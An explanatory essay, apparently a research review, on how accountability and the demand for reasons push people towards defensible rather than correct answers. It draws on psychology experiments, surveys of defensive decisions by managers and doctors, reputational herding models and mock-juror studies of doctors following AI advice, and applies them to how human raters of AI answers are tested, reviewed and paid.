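Tetlock and colleagues had considered that people facing an unknown audience might take a lazier course and hedge, moving towards the midpoint of the scale to avoid sharp disagreement with anyone. The results show little sign of this. Opinions averaged 4.68 with an unknown audience and 4.80 with none, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. The article nevertheless concludes that such audiences lead people to "balanced, middle-ground policy stands". The thoughts people listed are evidence of balance, but there is much less evidence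 that their opinions moved to the middle. However, such a move would be hard to detect when the average was already so close to the midpoint.

More complex thinking has sometimes led to better judgments. Tetlock and colleagues cite his earlier experiments, in which people who expected to justify their views relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident when predicting other people's behaviour. But Tetlock and Boettger reported in a companion article the same year that accountability magnifies the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information makes people's predictions less extreme. Someone who takes even useless considerations seriously may give a vaguer answer than the evidence supports.

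#### Deciding first and explaining later

Among people who stated their opinions first, accountability instead lowered the complexity of their thinking, from 1.64 without an audience to between 1.32 and 1.47 with one. They had already decided and were collecting reasons why they were right. Stating opinions first made no significant difference to people who expected no audience, so commitment alone did not narrow their thinking.

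A rater who clicks on an answer and then fills in a box marked "reason" resembles Tetlock's participants who stated their opinions first, and a reviewer may learn little from her reason about what she weighed. If she writes the reason before choosing, she could change her mind, but a reviewer whose opinions she knows could also influence her. The comparison is loose, because none of Tetlock's four issues has an answer that a participant could have checked.

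#### Whose convention?

A known audience does not always want the moderate option. Tetlock and colleagues mention research in which negotiators find it harder to reach a compromise when they must justify the outcome to the people they represent. Those people favour toughness, so negotiators have to defend any concession.

*Do the Right Thing*, an article on accountability among managers, gives an example from advertising agencies. Research staff are likely to favour their supervisors' analytical style, and creative staff to favour personal judgment. If both groups have to justify their decisions, each may lean further towards its own style, and the two may find it harder to agree. Similarly, two raters with different reviewers could each give the answer their own reviewer expects and still disagree with each other. A developer who saw only their choices might mistake the disagreement for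 random error.

### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Having to give reasons can change a choice even without an audience, because people can give only the reasons they are able to put into words, which may not be the ones that influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. Wilson and Schooler (*Thinking too much*, 1991) studied how trying to explain a judgment affects it.

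In one study, 49 students tasted five strawberry jams, which the experimenters had picked to cover a range of quality as judged by trained tasters. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from the book *Open Minded* published in The MIT Press Reader, reports that the second group's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with those of the trained tasters. For the students who had explained their preferences, the correlation was 0.11.

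Wilson and Schooler argue that looking for reasons directs attention to the wrong features. A student may notice that a jam is chunky, because chunkiness is easy to name, and then rate the jam as if chunkiness mattered to her more than it does.

In their second study, 243 students chose between university courses. The standard was the opinions of students who had already taken the courses. Analysing reasons again made the students' choices agree less with the standard, although the effect was weaker. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Thinking Too Much*, the students who gave reasons did not rate the courses significantly differently from the controls, but were less likely to register for the highly rated ones.

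A third group in the course study had to assess every piece of information about every course, and their choices suffered more. Wilson and Schooler suggest that evaluating many attributes makes people's judgments more moderate, so good and bad options look more alike. Some rating tasks similarly require raters to score several qualities of an answer separately.

The jam study's evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Its sample of forty-nine people, split into two groups, is small for comparing correlations. According to the MIT Press Reader, most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up their memories of the tastes. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five is too few to settle the matter. Students may also have adjusted their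 ratings to match what they had just written, in case someone checked for consistency. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel have made a teaching video based on the experiment, but a classroom demonstration isn't a replication.

#### The wrong poster

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) extended the finding two years later in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. They invited 43 women to look at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, which had been popular in a pretest. The other three had been much less popular and included a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others answered questions about their studies and career plans. Each woman then took a poster home.

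Of the 21 women who had not explained their preferences, 20 chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. When the experimenters telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choices. Later satisfaction is a better test than agreement with experts, because people are entitled to like a jam that experts dislike. Still, the difference in choices amounts to seven women, and the study came from the laboratory that had proposed the theory.

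The women in this experiment had no audience for their reasons or choices. The instructions told them that they would not have to hand in their reasons, the experimenter threw the pages away in front of them, and the posters were rolled up so that she could not see which one each woman took. The effect therefore came from giving reasons. Nearly everyone who was not asked for reasons chose a painting, the conventional option. Giving reasons favoured the humorous posters, apparently because it is easier to say what is good about them than about a Monet.

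A demand for reasons favours whichever option people find easiest to talk about, which is only sometimes the conventional one. The answer "2%" has an advantage because the calculation is the reason. A correct judgment based on experience is harder to justify. An editor may sense that one of two essays is better written without being able to say why, while the worse essay may have more features she can name, such as headings or a longer list of examples.

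Putting one's thinking into words can hurt performance even when a problem has a right answer. Wilson and colleagues cite research by Schooler and others on insight problems, which people typically solve in a sudden flash, where people who tried to put their solutions into words did worse than people who did not. They also cite their own earlier experiment, in which people who knew little about politics changed their opinions after analysing their reasons, while well-informed people did not. If the same holds for raters, requiring written reasons should do the least harm when they know the subject well.

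### Explaining a choice without being judged on it

Simonson and Nowlis (2000), in *The Role of Explanations and Need for Uniqueness in Consumer Decision Making*, argue that people who have to explain a decision choose between reasons rather than options. The option they favour then depends on the kind of reason they like to give. This complicates the findings of Simonson's first experiments, eleven years earlier.

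Some people like to give unusual reasons. Psychologists call the wish to be different from others "need for uniqueness", and it is stronger in some people than in others. Simonson and Nowlis predicted that people with a strong need for uniqueness would pick unconventional reasons when asked to explain themselves, and would then make the unconventional choices those reasons supported. They tested this in a series of studies that compared people with a stronger and weaker need for uniqueness, both when they had to give reasons and when they did not. Participants decided, for example, whether to switch to a brand that was on sale, whether to choose a compromise option, and how to respond to a possible loss.

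As predicted, people with a high need for uniqueness were more likely to make unconventional choices if they had to explain them. Simonson and Nowlis also report that the effect of giving reasons did not come from a wish to look rational or from concern about evaluation.

They then looked at three conditions that encourage conformity and could therefore limit the effect:

- Participants expected other people to evaluate their decisions.
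- Participants received explicit information about what other people preferred.
- Participants heard that they had done badly on earlier decisions.

All three are common in supervised work. A rater faces all of them if her reviewer audits her choices, shows her the majority answer and tells her when she disagreed with it.

Accountability had little effect on compromise choices in Simonson's larger study, which may be partly because the study combined giving reasons with being evaluated. If giving reasons pushes some people away from the middle option while evaluation pushes most people towards it, the effects could partly cancel out. This explanation came after the fact, though, and Simonson did not measure the need for uniqueness in 1989 in a way that would test it.

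Findings about the need for uniqueness also call for caution. Experimenters can randomly assign who has to give reasons, but not who has a high need for uniqueness, and people who score highly on it may differ in other ways. Tetlock and colleagues tested another personality trait, social anxiety. They expected people who had more of it to move further towards the views of a known audience, but found almost no relationship. Maimaran and Simonson (2011) do list the need for uniqueness and giving reasons among the influences on the compromise effect, alongside culture and how much a person enjoys thinking.

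Given this finding, a rater who enjoys being different could use a written explanation to argue either for a correct answer that others would miss or for an unusual answer that is wrong.

### An audience and a wish to be right

Quinn and Schlenker (2002) asked participants to make a business decision after learning that another member of their group favoured a particular solution. That solution was worse than the alternatives, so the researchers could tell conformity from good judgment. Some participants expected to explain their own decision to this group member, and the rest did not. Before the task, the researchers had used a priming exercise, meant to bring a goal to mind indirectly, to focus participants either on getting along with others or on being accurate.

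The people who were both accountable and focused on accuracy resisted the poor solution and made better decisions than the other three groups, which conformed.

The group with the accuracy goal and no audience is the most informative, because its members wanted to be right and still conformed. Participants apparently examined the suggestion closely enough to reject it only when they expected a conversation with someone who disagreed. Accountability improved their judgment here, even though they knew the audience's view and that view was wrong. The acceptability heuristic predicts the most conformity in that situation.

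Participants in the experiment who wanted to get along conformed with or without an audience, so the result does not show that accountability causes conformity in people with that goal. Other laboratories have also often failed to reproduce results that depend on goal priming. A developer who wanted raters to care about accuracy would presumably tell them directly and pay them for being accurate. That might work better than priming, but it might instead teach raters to treat agreement with the reviewer as accuracy.

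### Which conditions favour which option

The table combines these results. "Reasons required" means the person has to state reasons, whether or not anyone will judge them, and "evaluation expected" means an audience will judge the choice. The last column covers only the experiments described so far, and a "no" there means the direction is inferred from neighbouring rows or from theory. None of the experiments asked people to choose between two written answers, one of them right. The closest task was Quinn and Schlenker's business decision.

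| Audience's views | Reasons required | Evaluation expected | Accuracy stressed | What should gain | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audience | No | No | No | The compromise, if there is one | Yes, with products (Simonson) |
| No audience | Yes | No | No | Whatever is easiest to put into words, conventional or not | Yes, with jams and courses (Wilson and Schooler) and posters (Wilson and colleagues) |
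| No audience, high need for uniqueness | Yes | No | No | The unconventional option | Yes, with consumer choices (Simonson and Nowlis) |
| Unknown | Yes | Yes | No | An option with an argument anyone would accept; thinking that covers both sides | Yes, with products (Simonson) and political opinions (Tetlock and colleagues); unclear for compromises |
| Unknown | No | Yes | No | The option with the smallest possible error | Only through ratings of expected criticism (Simonson) |
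| Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | The correct option, even if it is unusual | No |
| Known | Yes | Yes | No | The audience's view | Yes, with political opinions, but only when people wrote down their thoughts first (Tetlock and colleagues) |
| Known | No | Yes | No | The audience's view | No |
| Known | Yes | Yes | Yes | The correct option, even if the audience disagrees | Yes, in one experiment (Quinn and Schlenker) |
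| Known or unknown | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear, because the person wants to be right but cannot show why she is | No |

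## Do professionals choose the defensible answer when there is a right one?

Many managers and doctors say they sometimes choose the defensible answer over the right one. Economists have worked out why someone who cares about her reputation might copy a colleague she believes is wrong, and experiments with mock jurors have measured how much more they blame a doctor who departs from standard care or from an AI system's advice. None of this shows directly how often professionals get things wrong because they wanted an answer that was easy to defend.

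### Managers who admit to it

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They call a decision defensive when a manager thinks one option is best for the organisation but deliberately chooses another that protects her from possible negative consequences. This is narrower than a preference for whatever is easy to justify. Simonson's shoppers mostly used an easy argument to settle a doubt, whereas a defensive manager has already decided which option is best.

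On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the previous 12 months had a defensive component. Eighty percent reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that at least half of theirs were defensive.

Some managers gave examples. One was fairly confident that an external applicant would do a job better than an internal one, but hired the internal applicant under pressure from superiors. Another expected that keeping a senior colleague in the team would go badly, but did so to avoid a conflict, and reported that parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Avoiding conflict accounted for 35% of the examples and giving in to superiors for 19%.

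Unlike doctors, few managers were worried about the law. Artinger and colleagues cite a 2005 survey by Studdert and others in which 93% of American doctors reported some defensive practice, such as ordering clinically unnecessary scans or antibiotics. An unnecessary scan is somewhat like a hedged answer, since it guards against the error for which the doctor would be blamed. But defensive decisions aren't always cautious. An investor who buys an overvalued asset because everyone else is buying it protects himself while exposing his company to more risk.

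The survey figures depend on what managers remembered and were willing to admit. The researchers consider them conservative, because people tend to under-report this behaviour and because managers who feared embarrassing answers may not have passed the invitation on to their subordinates. But the figures could also be too high. Managers were first told that decisions in organisations are "frequently" of this kind, which may have encouraged them to find some. The question also covered any decision with a defensive "component", which could include choosing the best option and being glad that it was easy to defend. Nobody checked whether the rejected options really were better, so a manager who overrates her own judgment could have reported a decision as defensive when her superiors were right.

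Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams treated failures as something to learn from, with a correlation of −0.31. The same people supplied both answers, so general discontent with the job could explain part of this. The article also reports that managers with more experience in their area made fewer defensive decisions, but the coefficient in its regression table is positive, which would mean they made more, unless the researchers coded experience in reverse. The survey is therefore little help in judging whether experience reduces defensive decisions.

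*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on causes, from an experiment in which 315 managers responded to scenarios. Managers made more defensive decisions when they lacked both an authentic leader and psychological safety, the shared belief that a team will not punish people for taking risks such as admitting a mistake. Having either one was enough to offset the lack of the other. The researchers' first estimate is that defensive decisions cost the organisation they studied 10.8% of its annual revenue.

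### When agreeing looks like ability

A judge may have a reason to hide her opinion even if nobody is looking for someone to blame. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations can do well by copying other managers and ignoring their own information. Economists call this reputational herding.

In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest, and the second sees what the first decided. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which. A smart manager's private information helps predict whether the investment will pay off, while a dumb manager's is noise. Both care only about how able the labour market thinks they are.

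In a simplified example without the investment, Ann and Ben each have to say which of two answers is right, and Ann reports first. Each sees a signal, which is an impression of which answer is right. Half of all judges are able. Two able judges always see the same signal, while any other pair agrees half the time. An observer does not know the right answer and assumes that both judges report what they saw. In 800 such pairs, she would expect the following.

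| Ann | Ben | Pairs | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | Able | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Able | Not able | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Not able | Able | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Not able | Not able | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| **Total** | | **800** | **500** | **300** |

Ben is able in 300 of the 500 pairs that agree, so after an agreement the observer puts the probability that he is able at 300 ÷ 500 = 0.60. He is able in only 100 of the 300 pairs that disagree, so after a disagreement the probability is 100 ÷ 300 = 0.33. If Ben's impression differs from Ann's, he can raise his reputation from 0.33 to 0.60 by reporting her answer instead of his own. It makes no difference how sure he is that she is wrong, because the observer never finds out whether she is.

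A shrewder observer would realise that Ben has a reason to copy Ann and would stop treating agreement as evidence. Ben's reputation would then stay at 0.50 whenever he agreed with her. But if the observer still took disagreement at face value, disagreeing would lower Ben's reputation to 0.33, so he would keep copying Ann, and the observer would learn only her opinion from the two reports.

#### Once the truth can be checked

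Suppose now that the observer later learns the right answer. The effect on Ben depends on why able judges agree with each other.

Able judges may agree because they are always right, while other judges guess. In that case, an observer who checks the answer gives a judge who was right a 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67 probability of being able, and knows that a judge who was wrong is not able. Ann's report no longer affects Ben's reputation, so he gets no reward for agreement itself. If Ben knows only that their impressions differ, and both answers were equally likely to begin with, each of them has an even chance of being right and he gains nothing by copying her. If he has worked the problem out and is 90% sure of his answer, his expected reputation is 0.60 if he reports it and 0.07 if he copies Ann.

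But able judges can also make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same textbooks. Suppose their shared impression is right only 80% of the time. The table gives the observer's estimate of the probability that Ben is able once she knows the truth, and the number of pairs (out of the same 800) each figure is based on.

| | Ben was right | Ben was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Ann | 0.65 (240 of 370) | 0.46 (60 of 130) |
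| Disagreed with Ann | 0.53 (80 of 150) | 0.13 (20 of 150) |

Being wrong alone now hurts Ben's reputation much more than being wrong together with Ann, since two able judges would have made the same mistake. If he knows only that their impressions differ, copying gives him an expected reputation of 0.56, against 0.33 for honesty. He would have to be about 88% sure of his own answer before disagreeing was better for his reputation. Beedie School of Business' *Don't Follow the Herd* quotes Keynes's line that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". In this example, succeeding alone is slightly better for Ben's reputation than failing together with Ann (0.53 against 0.46).

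This version is closer to the original model, in which the labour market also sees how the investment turned out. Scharfstein and Stein thought managers would herd only if smart managers tended to make the same errors. In a comment on the article, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this holds only in a special case. In the simplest version of the model, that case is when both outcomes are equally likely at the start.

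Suppose again that able judges are always right, and that everyone knows the conventional answer is right 70% of the time on questions like this one. Ann backs the conventional answer, but Ben's impression points the other way. The two impressions are equally reliable, so they cancel out, and the chance that the conventional answer is right stays at 70%. Ben's expected reputation is 0.47 if he follows Ann and 0.20 if he doesn't, so he would not report his own impression even if the truth were checked perfectly.

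Professionals who follow earlier decisions aren't necessarily choosing the defensible answer over the right one, because a judge who cared only about being right might do the same. Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast reputational herding with statistical herding, in which people copy earlier decisions because these contain more information than they have themselves. They show that in some cases the two lead to exactly the same decisions. Security analysts, for example, tend to make correlated forecasting errors. Concern for reputation could explain this, but so could analysts reading the same reports or sensibly learning from each other.

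### What mock jurors hold against a doctor

How much a professional risks by making an unusual decision depends on how her audience reacts. For doctors, researchers can measure that reaction by asking members of the public to act as jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave about 2,000 American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system, which the hospital used routinely, recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

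Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors, all recruited in 2023 and 2024. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts use juries. The table gives the average ratings, with higher ratings meaning a lower risk of liability.

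| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US public, 2020 | US public, later study | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints 60.07 for one of the German doctors' ratings, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

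In the 2020 study, giving the standard dose added 0.68 points to a doctor's score whether or not she followed the AI's advice, and following the advice added 1.22 points whichever dose she gave. A doctor who gave a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice therefore scored higher than one who gave the standard dose against it. This suggests that an unconventional choice can be quite defensible if the person making it can point to an authority.

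Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the four ratings are in the same order, but the effects were much smaller. The gap between the best and worst ratings fell from 1.90 points to 0.71, and Americans' ratings of doctors who accepted and doctors who rejected nonstandard advice no longer differed significantly. German doctors were more lenient overall and rated a colleague who accepted the AI's advice about equally well whichever dose it recommended. Participants in all three later samples gave the lowest rating to the doctor who gave an unusual dose that the AI had not recommended, although the German public rated that doctor barely below the next lowest.

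#### Disagreeing with the machine

In radiology, the AI's advice is easier to compare with the truth. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and others in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with half when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

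The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the difference came entirely from whether the AI also missed the bleeding. This resembles the difference between Ben's two ways of being wrong. A juror could reasonably argue that an AI alert made the mistake worse because it gave the radiologist more reason to look again. It is harder to argue that a miss by the AI made her mistake more excusable, since it did not make the bleeding any harder to see, although it may have suggested that the scan was difficult.

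Telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong also affected their verdicts. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same group, in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the alert, nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 53% when she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Reading the scan twice gave jurors evidence of care but didn't help the patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion both times. AJMC (2026) points out that it is unknown whether a double reading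 would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, thinks disagreeing with AI is now risky enough to discourage radiologists from doing it. Patients would then have unnecessary scans and follow-up visits. But according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation as well as for rejecting a right one. The review proposes that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the advice, giving reasons other than that it came from an AI system.

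#### From blame to behaviour

The participants in these experiments judged decisions that a fictional doctor had already made, so the results measure the incentive but not whether real doctors act on it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds, 21 of whom (32%) were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the tool. The survey did not establish whether the worried radiologists did so less often.

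All the patients in these stories also came to harm, which makes unusual decisions look more dangerous to the doctor than they may be. As Tobia and colleagues note, her legal risk depends on two probabilities:

risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of being found liable if harm occurs.

Suppose a jury would find a doctor liable 40% of the time after an unusual treatment went wrong, and 20% of the time after a standard one did. The unusual treatment would still be legally safer if it was less than half as likely to cause harm. A doctor who is confident that the unusual treatment is much better can protect both herself and her patient by choosing it. She faces a conflict when it is only somewhat better, or when she isn't sure. This protection also depends on the fact that a patient who recovers does not sue. By contrast, a reviewer who dislikes an unusual answer can mark it down even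 if it is right.

### How reviewers treat novel work

Scientific reviewers judge work that is supposed to be new, usually before anyone can know whether it will succeed. If professionals generally preferred the conventional option, that preference should show up in these reviewers' judgments.

One experiment found that professional reviewers prefer the defensible answer. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a research university for *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own field, where they presumably saw more flaws. The researchers attribute these results to the limits of people's ability to evaluate new ideas rather than to reviewers' private interests.

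Journals seem to behave differently. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied submissions to 49 journals. They measured a paper's novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in its reference list were. More novel papers were more likely to be accepted, and editors favoured novelty even among papers with similar reviews. Papers that were conventional in most of their references also did better, so a paper could gain from being both novel and conventional.

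The two results don't necessarily conflict. A grant proposal describes planned work, while a submitted paper contains results that reviewers can examine, and reviewers may accept a novel idea more readily when they can see the evidence. The journal study was also observational. Researchers may hold back unusual work until it is especially strong, which would make novelty look like an advantage. Neither study measured whether the novel work was correct. Both provide evidence about how experts treat unusual work but little about accountability, because neither varied how much reviewers had to answer for their scores.

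### Three reasons for the same choice

A professional who picks the conventional answer over a better one may be afraid of blame, may be sensibly deferring to what others know, or may not have recognised the better answer. Her choice looks the same in each case, but her private beliefs and what would change her mind differ.

Someone who fears blame thinks the unusual answer is better but gives the usual one, like the manager who hired the internal applicant. She would choose differently if nobody could trace the decision to her. Someone who defers also starts out favouring the unusual answer, but concludes that the usual one is more likely to be right, as Ben does when it is right 70% of the time. Confidentiality would not change that choice, and deferring makes such a person more accurate on average. Someone who fails to recognise the better answer never favours it in the first place. Most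 of the clinicians who put the chance of disease near 95% probably belong in this group.

Showing raters the proof, which is three lines of arithmetic, is another way to tell them apart. It could persuade a rater who had never thought of 2%, or one who had thought of it but deferred to the majority. A rater who fears blame may have already done the arithmetic, so seeing it again would not change her choice.

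Only the surveys of managers and doctors, among the evidence above, isolate fear of blame, and they rely on people's reports of their own motives. A radiologist who agrees with an AI system against her own reading may be thinking of a lawsuit, or may know that the system often finds bleeds that she misses. If the researchers' interpretation is correct, the grant reviewers' behavior is best explained by a failure to recognize the right answer. The people in Quinn and Schlenker's experiment who conformed without an audience cannot have done so for fear of having to explain themselves.

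Accountability can also affect these causes in opposite directions. It makes people think harder, which should help some of them recognise an unusual answer that is right, but it also gives those who had already recognised it a reason to keep quiet. The same review could therefore improve one rater's choices and worsen those of a more knowledgeable colleague.

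## To whom do the people who rate AI answers have to answer?

Raters seem to answer mostly to people they never meet. Researchers decide who passes the entry test, reviewers check finished work, and whoever assembles the dataset decides which labels to keep. Comparisons between AI answers rarely come with an answer key, so these people often judge a rater by how often she agrees with someone else.

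Developers publish little about these arrangements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites Chalkidis's finding that the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. The best descriptions come from researchers who release their datasets, and press interviews with contractors provide some of the missing details.

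Accountability depends on what raters actually expect, which may differ from what a written procedure suggests. Simonson's accountable students, for example, were far from certain that they would have to justify their choices. The entries in the table are therefore inferences from the procedures.

| Arrangement | Does the rater expect to answer for her choice? | Audience | Does she know its view? |
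|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test marked against researchers' choices | Yes, during the test | The researchers | Partly, from guidelines and examples |
| Comparison with co-workers or a model | Only if she knows about it | Whoever runs the project | No |
| Review of finished work | Yes, perhaps without a chance to explain | Reviewers | Partly, from guidelines and any corrections |
| Written reasons | Yes, if she thinks someone will read them | Reviewers or researchers | Partly, from guidelines |
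| Discussion among raters | Yes, and she can argue back | Her colleagues | Yes, once they have spoken |
| Attention checks | Only for paying attention | Whoever runs the project | Yes, the expected response is obvious |
| Removal of unusual labels afterwards | No, unless pay or future work depends on it | None | Not applicable |

### Agreeing with the researchers

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, described their entry test for raters in unusual detail. They were building a cheap simulation of human feedback and needed real raters to compare it with. Five of the researchers, all students, judged a shared set of answer pairs and kept 25 pairs on which most of the five agreed. Thirty-four people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then judged those pairs as a test. The team kept the 16 whose judgments best matched its own, all with more than 70%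 agreement.

That threshold requires at least 18 matches out of 25, which someone clicking at random would reach about 2% of the time, so the test was good at keeping out careless people. It was less suited to finding people who recognise a correct but unusual answer, because pairs that most of the researchers agreed on were probably easier than average. If the disease question had been in the test and most of the five had believed "95%", applicants who had done the calculation would have lost a point.

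The guidelines that applicants read as part of the test told them to decide "based on your judgment and based on your own preference". An applicant who knew the team would compare her choices with its own might reasonably have wondered how literally to take that instruction.

Agreement with researchers may not be a good measure of a rater's work. According to *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), a team at the AI developer Anthropic found in 2022 that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed poorly on average, and that a rater's agreement with the researchers did not reliably indicate the overall quality of the conversations.

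Dubois and colleagues kept checking raters after the test by comparing their choices with those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. One rater agreed with GPT-4 only about 50% of the time, far less than the others did, so the team stopped working with this person and deleted their labels. Random clicking, the most likely explanation, would produce about that rate with two options. But the gap between random clicking and ordinary rating was not large, because a typical human rater matched the majority of three others only 66% of the time. The comparison could have influenced the remaining raters' choices only if they knew about it.

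### Reviewers, reasons and discussions

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for much later work, had fewer labels per question. Xu and colleagues list its preference data among the major datasets that either used one rater per item or merged several raters' views into a single label. If only one person rates an item, nobody can compare her rating with a colleague's, so any check has to come from a reviewer or a test.

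Raters for Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets had their scores checked by reviewers and compared with those of other raters. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters in the United States scored answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using guidelines that defined every level of each score. At least two people at the contracting firm Scale AI then reviewed each rating. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement between raters was fairly low at first and improved on every attribute after the contractor's checks. For helpfulness, it reached 0.706 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

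The improvement could mean that reviewers caught real mistakes, such as a rater overlooking a false statement, or that ratings moved towards whatever the reviewers thought. Agreement would rise in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from the figure which happened.

#### What raters write down

Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) wrote justifications for their choices, and the researchers used a language model to classify the factors the raters mentioned. Factors close to those in the guidelines, such as correctness, accounted for 90.1%, style for 5.9%, and sycophancy (echoing the user's question or views) for 1.4%. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance had worked.

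It may have worked, but the same figures would appear if raters had learned which reasons the project wanted. Earlier research cited in the article found that style and sycophancy substantially influence people's judgments. The jam experiments suggest that people write down the reasons they can name, and someone who expects a reviewer will also prefer reasons the reviewer accepts. "It is more correct" is safer to write than "it has nicer headings". The justifications are good evidence of which reasons raters thought were acceptable, but weaker evidence of what influenced their ratings.

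#### Talking it over

Gooding and Mansoor describe a 2020 project by Stiennon and others in which researchers and hired raters chose between summaries of online posts. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed them.

Of the arrangements in the table, discussion comes closest to the psychologists' experiments, since each person has to explain her choices to colleagues and soon learns their views. Quinn and Schlenker's results suggest that the effect of discussion depends on whether people are trying to be accurate or to get along. Either motive could have produced the 95%. One researcher may have pointed out an error the others had missed, or the less confident ones may have given way. The summaries had no answer key, so nobody could measure whether the agreed choices were better.

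### Working for "the client"

Many raters now work through firms that recruit professionals for AI developers. One such firm, Mercor, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. An AI system interviews applicants, and those hired must install software that tracks their time and is meant to stop them from using AI to do the rating.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes one of these workers, a contractor who used the pseudonym Katya. She wrote sample questions, ideal answers and criteria for judging answers, and other people then reviewed her work. Nobody told her whose AI she was training, and managers referred only to "the client". On her next project she assessed conversations on qualities such as tone and how well the chatbot followed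 instructions.

Katya had at least two audiences, reviewers who might correct her and a client whose tastes she could only infer from the instructions. With a list of criteria, a rater can defend a choice by pointing to the criterion it satisfies, which even an unknown audience should accept. Whether this favours the conventional answer depends on whether the criteria reward correctness that takes effort to check.

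In September 2026 the technology outlet 404 Media reported on contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers, and International Business Times summarised the findings in *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, and reviewers audit their colleagues' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive phrasing or suspiciously fast completion. Under the guidelines, reviewers are not to explain why they suspect someone. One worker called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP", and Mercor confirmed that it removes people who break the rule against it.

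If that worker is right, contractors face the most serious penalty for how they do the work, not for which answer they prefer. But a few anonymous interviews cannot settle this, and contractors do not always know why others lost their jobs. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of a Business Insider report mentions "opaque dismissals" among contractors who worked on AI for Uber and Google. Contractors who cannot tell why someone was dismissed may become cautious about everything, including making unusual choices. This is a guess, since the report is about working conditions and does not cover those choices.

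Deadlines could have a similar effect even without an audience. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert said that her client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that contractors received no pay for tasks that ran over. Checking three lines of arithmetic takes longer than recognising the answer one expected, so a rater who loses money by being slow has a reason to pick "95%" even if she never thinks about a reviewer.

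These controls also miss things. Another contractor told 404 Media that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer.

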